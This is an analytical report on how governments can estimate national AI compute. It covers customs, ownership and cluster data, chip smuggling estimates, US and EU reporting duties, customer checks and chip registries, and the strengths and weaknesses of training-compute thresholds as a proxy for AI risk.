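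In a small country, a single campus can greatly change the national total. One at Sines in Portugal had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 470,000 by the end of September 2027.

### Why the national shares differ

Epoch AI's own datasets give China anything from 5% to 15% of the world's AI compute:

| Method | What it measures | United States | China |
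|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | Performance of published clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Customs and production | Compute since 2022, by destination | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership | Chips held at the end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5% |

The list of clusters is a sample, and it can be badly skewed without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the customs-based shares are exactly right, with 72% of compute in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. If researchers found 16% of the American compute, 23% of the Chinese and 8% of the rest, their list would cover about 15% of the world's total, as the real one did, but it would show the United States with about 75% and China with about 15%. Quite small differences in how often organisations publicise their machines could produce this skew.

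The list and the database also cover different dates. The list is a snapshot from the spring of 2025, and the American share of new compute has risen since then. The list includes some older machines that the database leaves out because it starts in 2022.

Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between the ownership and customs figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Chinese companies own about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total of 20.2 million, and adding the median estimate would raise that to roughly 8%. Customs records can include some smuggled chips, since China recorded the servers from Malaysia as imports though Malaysia did not record most of them as exports.

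For a government, the customs-based share is the better guide to how much compute is in a country, because it does not depend on clusters being publicly reported. The list of clusters is more useful for finding out who runs which cluster, because it includes names and locations.

### Smuggled, idle and military chips

The range for smuggled chips is wide because the evidence consists largely of allegations. Epoch AI made one estimate from reported cases of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. It made another from the number of sellers in China and how much they trade. Both estimates should cover the same chips, and their ranges overlap substantially. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025.

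Researchers can sometimes trace the routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. This method works well for finding suspicious companies, but it cannot produce a national total.

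Some chips that reach a territory sit unused. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same speed, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% of all the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Whether it belongs in China's total depends on how the analyst treats Hong Kong, but either way it can't yet be used to train a model.

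Nvidia's revenue includes chips that end up with armed forces, so the world total should include them too. But the owners have strong reasons to keep the location and purpose of these machines secret, and a satellite image of a large building with a power line is not enough to establish either.

All of these estimates also depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Nvidia figures rely on the company reporting computing revenue separately from networking revenue, which it could stop doing. The Amazon sales estimate depends partly on the data centre estimates, which depend partly on Amazon's announcements, so agreement between the two datasets is weaker confirmation than it looks.

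### What a government could add

A government has better records than Epoch AI for its own territory. Its customs service holds individual declarations that give the importer's name, a description of the goods and their value, while outsiders usually see only totals. Officials could ask importers for the model and number of chips, and subtract any that are later re-exported. Tax authorities have companies' claims for equipment spending, which could help identify owners who bought chips from a domestic supplier. Whether officials may use confidential records for this purpose depends on national law.

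Electricity data would be most useful for detecting idle chips. A grid operator knows the size of a site's connection and how much power the site uses, so it can tell a working data centre from an empty one. But it cannot tell from a meter whether the electricity is going to an AI cluster or another heavy user, and its data would miss power that sites generate themselves. Colossus 1, for example, relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power.

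Comparing these records could reveal discrepancies that no single record would show. Suppose a company has declared imports of 20,000 B200s for a site. At 2 kilowatts each, they would use about 40 megawatts. If the meter shows 90 megawatts, the site either does a lot of other work or has chips that were imported under another name, and an official could ask the company which. If it shows 5 megawatts, most of the chips are probably idle or somewhere else.

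Re-exports are harder to track because a chip can leave the country without a truthful declaration. US policymakers are increasingly interested in location verification, which Tavenner describes as a set of methods for finding where a chip is. These methods would replace an inference from trade data with a direct check, but only for chips that support them.

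## Legal duties to report compute to the government

Officials can infer the number of chips at a site from customs declarations and electricity meters, but a reporting law requires someone who knows the number to disclose it. What the government learns depends on who has to report. The owner of a cluster or data centre can give its location and size, but may not know what its tenants are running. A cloud company knows which customers rent a lot of compute. A developer knows how much compute went into a particular model, wherever in the world it was trained. Only the owners' reports could be added up to get a national total.

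### The American rules of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect three kinds of report. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Cloud companies had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

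The duty on developers applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The duty on owners applied to clusters housed in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second.

The order did not say how precise the operations had to be, so the cluster threshold could mean about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or about 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site needs between 70 and 140 megawatts. The two thresholds fit together well, because a cluster at exactly 10^20 operations per second could train a model at the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at peak speed, or five weeks at a third of its peak.

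Commerce began in January 2024 with a one-off mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed making the reports regular. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so a group of linked sites could have counted as a single cluster.

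Companies would have sent a notice every quarter covering their plans for the next six months. A developer planning to start a large training run in August, for example, would have had to include it in the notice due April 15. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had 30 days to answer, and could have asked for clarifications within another seven days. A company that stopped all reportable activities would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

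BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all or nearly all models in use were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A year later, Grok 4 was trained with five times that number, so the rule would have covered more companies over time unless BIS raised the thresholds.

The proposal had two weaknesses as a source for a national index. First, the draft regulation did not list the location and capacity of clusters among the topics BIS had to ask about, although the order required BIS to collect them and BIS could still have asked. The listed topics were all about models: training, ownership and protection of the weights (the model's parameters), test results, and other safety and security matters. Second, the duty to report applied to American companies' foreign branches as well as to anyone in the United States. Unless officials first sorted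 the clusters by location, a total would have combined clusters in the United States with American companies' clusters abroad.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final. The duty to report models and clusters lasted less than fifteen months, and in practice the government collected the reports through a survey. A separate January 2024 proposal, also unfinished, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain training runs. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, but the requirement to report training runs came from Biden's order.

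### The 2026 rule on remote access

The federal government has since returned to the question of who rents compute, this time through export controls. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced American chips could still rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way. ("Super intelligence" is simply the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, following another executive order.)

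The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the sender knows that the data centre will supply significant compute to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

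"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

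A Malaysian data centre that rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer would need a licence, because the chips' combined score is 15.8 million. Splitting the chips between two connected buildings would not avoid the requirement, because the rule adds up the compute in linked data centres. Signing the contract after the chips arrive would not avoid it either, because a later change of customer can also trigger the requirement. Data centres that were already supplying this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk future export restrictions.

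This threshold is roughly 65 to 130 times lower than the 2023 order's threshold for clusters. Running at their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need over four years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule is therefore much better suited to finding ordinary commercial rentals by Chinese companies than to identifying the largest training runs.

The rule also produces some information about where chips are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there high. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment as required. Licence applications and these reports could give officials a partial record of new chips in the five countries, which would be especially useful in Malaysia, where customs records point to large-scale smuggling.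 But the rule doesn't create an inventory of compute in the United States, where most of the world's compute is.

The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide chip licensing system that Commerce never enforced. A narrower rule in January 2026 had already included customer checks. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that BIS began to consider licences for chips such as the H200 to China case by case, on conditions that included these checks and safeguards on remote access.

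### The bills before Congress

In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals in Congress that would regulate frontier AI directly. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals are mainly about what models can do, and none of the published summaries mentions a register of clusters or regular reports on compute.

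The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its original requirements as model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under both bills, independent organisations would do the testing.

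The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring compute reporting. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, and officials would need to know how much a company was using to limit it, so this power would probably lead to reports from at least the companies concerned. But *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, but not compute. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, and most of the measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law.

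California's SB 53 of 2025 uses the 10^26 threshold to decide which developers must publish safety information, and separately calls for an inventory of computing infrastructure in the state.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the duty on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. This is a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Training compute is a disputed guide to risk.

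A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The second condition matters because companies reserve compute for a large run well in advance and usually know before training ends that the model will qualify. The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

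Developers need a way to calculate the figure, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models describe two. One starts from the hardware:

*training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved*

For 10,000 H100s that run for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, this comes to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify the Commission. The other method starts from the model, and applies to the most common kinds of network:

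*training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Training it on two trillion more tokens would put it over.

The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which includes the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk.

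The figures cover models sold or released in the EU, regardless of where the developer trained them. A company that trains a model in Iowa and offers it in Paris has to notify the Commission, while one that trains in Finland and never offers the model in Europe does not. Adding up the notifications would therefore not give an estimate of the compute located in the EU or in any one member state. Developers could also train several models one after another on the same chips, so total training compute is a poor guide to the number of chips they used.

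### Energy reports from data centres

A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year on their energy and water use, their share of renewable energy and the waste heat they reuse. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. At about 1.25 kilowatts of IT power per chip, 500 kilowatts can power about 400 H100s, so the directive covers some sites less than a hundredth the size of those in the American order.

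The reports go into a European database, and the Commission publishes totals by country but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Of the current duties, this comes closest to providing an official national count, but it counts data centres and their electricity. An analyst could use the totals to calculate an upper limit on the number of AI chips in a country. For example, sites reporting a total of 1,000 megawatts of IT power could hold at most 800,000 H100s, and the true number would be far lower because many of the sites do other work. Operators also report server capacity, but they use a measure designed for ordinary servers and do not have to state how many accelerators they have.

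The United States has tended to estimate data centres' electricity use rather than ask operators to report it. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, estimated that data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. Congress had asked for the study, but it relied mainly on equipment shipments and assumptions about how much power each type of equipment uses. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, has long collected data on electricity sales from utilities, but these data don't show data centres separately because utilities group their customers into broad classes such as residential and commercial.

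The EIA can compel companies to report their energy use. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners, whose sites resemble AI data centres from the outside, to complete an emergency survey. An industry group and a mining company sued, arguing that the agency had skipped the normal public comment period. Within weeks the EIA agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was about procedure, so the agency remained free to start again with a proper consultation, but the case shows how quickly companies can stop a rushed survey.

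None of these duties feeds an official national total of AI compute:

| Duty | Who reports | What the government learns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reports | Owners | Location and total compute of the largest clusters | Order revoked in January 2025 |
| US model reports | Developers | Training plans, security and test results | Order revoked in January 2025 |
| US remote-access rule | Exporters and foreign data centres | Large rentals by Chinese companies, and some chip shipments | In force |
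| EU AI Act | Developers | Training compute of models offered in the EU | In force |
| EU energy reporting | Data centre operators | Power, energy and water use of each site | In force |

The cluster reports would have been the best source, but even they would have omitted a company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each. Together, those clusters would have twice as much compute as Colossus 1 had in early 2025.

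### Customer checks and a chip registry

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent more than a set amount of compute and report suspicious ones, as banks must do with their clients. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that the checks covered frontier developers but exempted most customers.

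Egan and Heim see an advantage in their scheme over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer or limit its use at any time. The 2026 remote-access rule adopts part of this approach but targets customers from particular countries. Egan and Heim's scheme would clearly cover an American start-up that rented 100,000 H100s in Texas, while the rule would not.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposes a larger role for cloud companies, which would secure their machines, keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them. Heim and his co-authors argue that cloud companies can use such information to work out how much compute a job has consumed and whether it is large-scale training or inference,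 without reading the customer's data or code. A training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, whereas the load from inference rises and falls with users' demand.

A customer who wanted to avoid notice could divide a job among several providers or disguise its usage pattern, although both would probably make training slower or more expensive. Companies with their own clusters, such as Meta, are a larger gap because no outside cloud company could report on them, and Google would be reporting on itself.

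A chip registry would close that gap. In the version that Sastry and colleagues discuss, chip makers and sellers would report all transfers of advanced chips, and an international registry would record who held how many. Each chip would need a unique identifier that is hard to remove or copy. Inspectors could then visit a data centre, check a sample of chips against the registry and look into any that were missing.

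A registry is the only one of these proposals that would directly produce a national total, provided it recorded each chip's location as well as its owner. No such registry exists. TSMC's dominance in manufacturing would make one easier to start, because most new chips could be registered at one company. But chip designers had already sold over 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and officials would have to find and register those or wait until they became obsolete. China would also have to take part for the registry to cover Huawei's chips. Smugglers would not report their transfers, though a registry could show which buyer had last held a missing chip.

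### Secrecy, cost and legal authority

Companies regard the size and location of their clusters as commercial secrets, since a competitor could use them to work out when a company's next model is due. A collection of reports containing these details would also attract spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Federal Register proposal would have treated every answer as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence.

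This protects companies but makes a public index harder to produce. With at most 15 companies reporting, any one of them could subtract its own holdings from a published total and learn a good deal about its rivals. A government could instead publish a range or a growth rate and keep the exact figures for its own officials. The EU makes a similar compromise by publishing energy totals by country, an approach that works better where there are many sites.

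Privacy is a bigger concern with customer checks, because cloud companies also hold data from hospitals, law firms and political organisations. The most effective safeguard is a high threshold. Someone who rents eight chips for a week would never appear in a report, and few private individuals can afford to rent ten thousand. Heim and his co-authors would also restrict the checks to billing and other technical information. That helps less when a regulator wants to verify a suspicion, because the patterns could be ambiguous and the obvious next step would be to look at what the customer is running.

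Reporting seems to be a small burden for the companies concerned. BIS estimated that it would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, for businesses that spend billions of dollars on data centres. Customer checks would be a larger burden because they involve many more transactions. The remote-access rule may be especially awkward for operators with several linked sites, and Morrison Foerster suggests that these operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

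Legal authority has been the most serious problem in the United States. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information about whether American industry can support national defence. BIS therefore argued that the armed forces would need reliable AI models, and that it had to know which companies could build them and how secure they were. The argument is reasonable for models that the military might buy, but it is an indirect basis for supervising AI companies for public safety. The remote-access rule is also disputed, with Morrison Foerster calling some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

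Although the 2023 order was revoked, a president could still use the Defense Production Act to order new reports for as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers. The next president could cancel them just as quickly. The European duties are harder to remove because they are in legislation. A company that ignores the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

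## What a regulator can and cannot infer from national compute figures

A regulator with a count of chips, whether companies reported them or officials estimated them, can calculate the largest training run that the chips would allow:

*largest training run = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds*

The European Commission gives developers this hardware method for measuring a training run, but here it is applied to a run that may never take place.

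Take a country with 20,000 H100s. Each can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the largest possible run is:

*20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP*

A country with 20,000 H100s has enough compute to train a model with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in California's law. But it assumes that one company controls every chip. If ten companies have 2,000 H100s each, none of them can train a model with more than about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is below both thresholds.

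The 90-day limit is a weak assumption, since any of the ten companies could reach 10^25 by training for 145 days instead. The companies could also work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run through distributed training, which divides a run among separate sites.

A regulator therefore needs to know how much compute each company holds as well as the total. With the same assumptions, about 3,200 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and about 32,000 can reach 10^26. Half as many would be enough for a six-month run.

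### Uses for oversight

There is no public evidence that any government regularly uses a national compute count to supervise AI developers, though several have collected some of the information they would need to do so.

The simplest use of national compute figures is to find out who could train a frontier model. The largest developers are already well known, so a list would be most useful for finding companies with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of chips, which could train a model using more than 10^25 operations without attracting much attention. The cluster reports under President Biden's order would have missed most of these companies because they covered only clusters equivalent to at least 50,000 H100s. The Commerce Department's 2024 survey went to companies that officials had already identified, so it was unlikely to reveal any new ones.

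Repeated counts could also show when new companies are about to cross a threshold. The world's stock of AI compute recently grew about 2.6-fold in a year. A company with 2,000 H100s whose stock grew at that rate could reach 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day run after about six months, and 10^26 after about three years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used the total stock of compute to forecast that between 103 and 306 models worldwide would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Developers' notices to the European Commission give a narrower warning, since a company unaware of the rule would not send one.

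Officials could compare a company's declared training runs with the number of chips it has. This can show that a run was too large for those chips, but not whether the company is hiding a larger run. If a company with 2,000 H100s reports a 90-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it must have used other chips, perhaps abroad. But a company with 20,000 H100s that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might be telling the truth or hiding a run nearly seven times as large. To find out, officials would need records of how long the chips ran and for what. The EU's AI Office can request some of this for a particular model, but it does not routinely receive a count of the developer's chips.

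Finally, the number of models above a threshold helps a regulator decide how many people to hire and how much testing to budget for. If a thorough review of a model takes five people one month, the models in Kumar and Manning's forecast would need between 43 and 128 person-years of work. Many governments would struggle to provide that. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) describes a severe shortage of technical AI staff in government, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) asks how the EU's AI Office will spread its scarce resources. The closest official example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate of how many companies its proposed reporting rule would cover, though this was not a staffing plan.

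*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system that would support most of these uses. Companies would have duties much like those in the 2023 American order, and governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part. Officials could then check the declared runs against the known capacity.

### What the chips are doing

A national total does not show how the chips are used. A company can train a model on its H100s in the spring and use them to serve customers in the summer, and neither customs records nor satellite images would reveal the change. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after devoting a larger share to R&D in 2024.

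Even R&D compute goes mostly to work other than final training runs, such as experiments. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending before going public, and found that final training runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three. So the formula gives a ceiling, and a regulator who treated it as a forecast would expect much larger models than companies usually train.

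The user of a cluster can also change while its chips stay in place. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A list of owners would not show that a different developer now controlled what ran there.

National compute figures also leave out the computing power that companies use abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but can use Google's data centres around the world, so a British regulator would learn very little about the models the company could train from even a perfect count of the chips in Britain. The regulator would learn more by asking the company.

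*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared seven countries and the EU and found that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of private clusters or show how much of their capacity is in use. The paper therefore lists known facilities without presenting them as national totals, which is a sensible precaution for regulators too.

### The frontier labs' share

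Most of the world's AI compute probably belongs to, or works for, someone other than the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published separate estimates for each developer in September. The last column here applies the formula to them, again at 40% of 16-bit speed for 90 days:

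| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 4 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 2 × 10^27 |

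Each of these ceilings is several times the size of the Grok 4 training run, partly because it assumes that a developer stops all other work and connects all its data centres.

The estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the time, and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were in operation and the share rises to 51%. So the claim that most compute is outside these five developers depends heavily on a guess about installation times. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could raise the share by up to five percentage points.

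The rest of the compute goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and AI unrelated to chatbots. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements on social media, used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates that Epoch AI cites. A country's total could grow a lot because one company improved its advertising, without any change in who could train a frontier model.

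National totals may become a better guide if the leading developers take a larger share. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, increase their compute by a third more than the world does each year, and have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, which is consistent with some movement in that direction. The industry as a whole would have to expand much faster for both to keep that up for long.

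### Falling costs

The same amount of compute also achieves more each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of a given level of performance fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). It fell fastest when that level was new, by 66% a quarter, and slowed to 32% a quarter after two years.

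Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier research that found falls from about 3-fold, on one mathematics benchmark, to 1,000-fold.

A regulator can't multiply a chip count by 13 each year, because that figure comes from prices, which also reflect cheaper chips and companies' decisions to accept smaller profits or larger losses. The prices are also for running a model, whereas a training threshold concerns the compute used to train one.

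*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that had needed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. A country's companies could therefore train much more capable models even if the country added no chips in that time.

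Counting in H100-equivalents also misses some hardware improvements. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on an Epoch AI index, much faster than compute did. That index also reflects memory and the links between chips.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Regulators care about compute mainly because they care about risk, but the connection is indirect. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that each of these relationships is imperfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Errors can fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until their scores jumped at around 2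 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Harm also depends on factors unrelated to chips, including who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and no model in use in mid-2024 exceeded the American threshold. Known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private training data, appear in models trained with far less compute than either threshold. Hooker also thinks the laws define FLOP too loosely, which lets developers manipulate the figure.

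Much of Hooker's evidence that compute is a poor guide to performance comes from small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The comparison is weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the Commission's second formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama 3 still did better with a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's general point about efficiency. But both models were well below 10^25 FLOP, so the example does not show a threshold covering a weaker model while missing a more capable one.

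Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter that triggers notification and closer scrutiny, and to decide on safeguards only after testing the model. A regulator needs a filter that works before training starts, when there is no model to test and no users to count. A developer also can't easily avoid the filter by using less compute, because doing so with the same methods generally produces a worse model.

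Other laws also use crude filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, without implying that a platform with 44 million is safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position on compute, and adds that it should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

When a compute threshold is used only to select models for evaluation, the main burden on harmless models above it is an unnecessary evaluation. The filter is less useful for dangerous models that it misses, since nobody looks at them again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways this could happen. For example, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original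 training.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year to capture a fixed percentage of new models, together with a risk index combining several measures. The moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a model that could help someone build a weapon would drop out of scope once enough larger models appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous. Heim and Koessler also expect to update thresholds. They see better algorithms as a reason to lower them. Reasons to raise them include evaluations showing that models above the threshold pose little risk, or the threshold starting to catch many small companies.

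### Reasoning models and test-time compute

Reasoning models have made training-compute thresholds more likely to miss something important. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so their performance depends partly on how much compute the user lets them use.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that spending ten times as much compute on a task improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, the compute used for the initial large training run. By this rule, a model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would perform about as well as one pre-trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The smaller model would be below both thresholds even though it performed like a model above them.

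The rule has limits because many methods stop improving with more compute past some point, although developers have been pushing that point back quickly. The gains are also largest for tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and some mathematics, so a single conversion rate hides a lot of variation.

Counting inference too would be a hard way to fix the threshold, because the same model would be exempt when one person asked it a quick question and regulated when another left it working for a week. Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models whose later training enables them to benefit from a lot of inference, but admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

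The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem, because one of its recitals counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler advised against counting later training, partly because it usually added only about 1% to the total. They gave that advice before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and it now looks out of date because developers have since put much more compute into teaching models to reason. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that the Act's wording would still have to be stretched considerably to cover the main source of a reasoning model's ability.

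Ord also expected inference to make it harder for governments to track frontier models through the largest data centres, because companies can spread inference over many smaller sites. So far, companies have kept building bigger data centres. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have more than five times as much compute by July 2026 as Colossus 1 had in early 2025.

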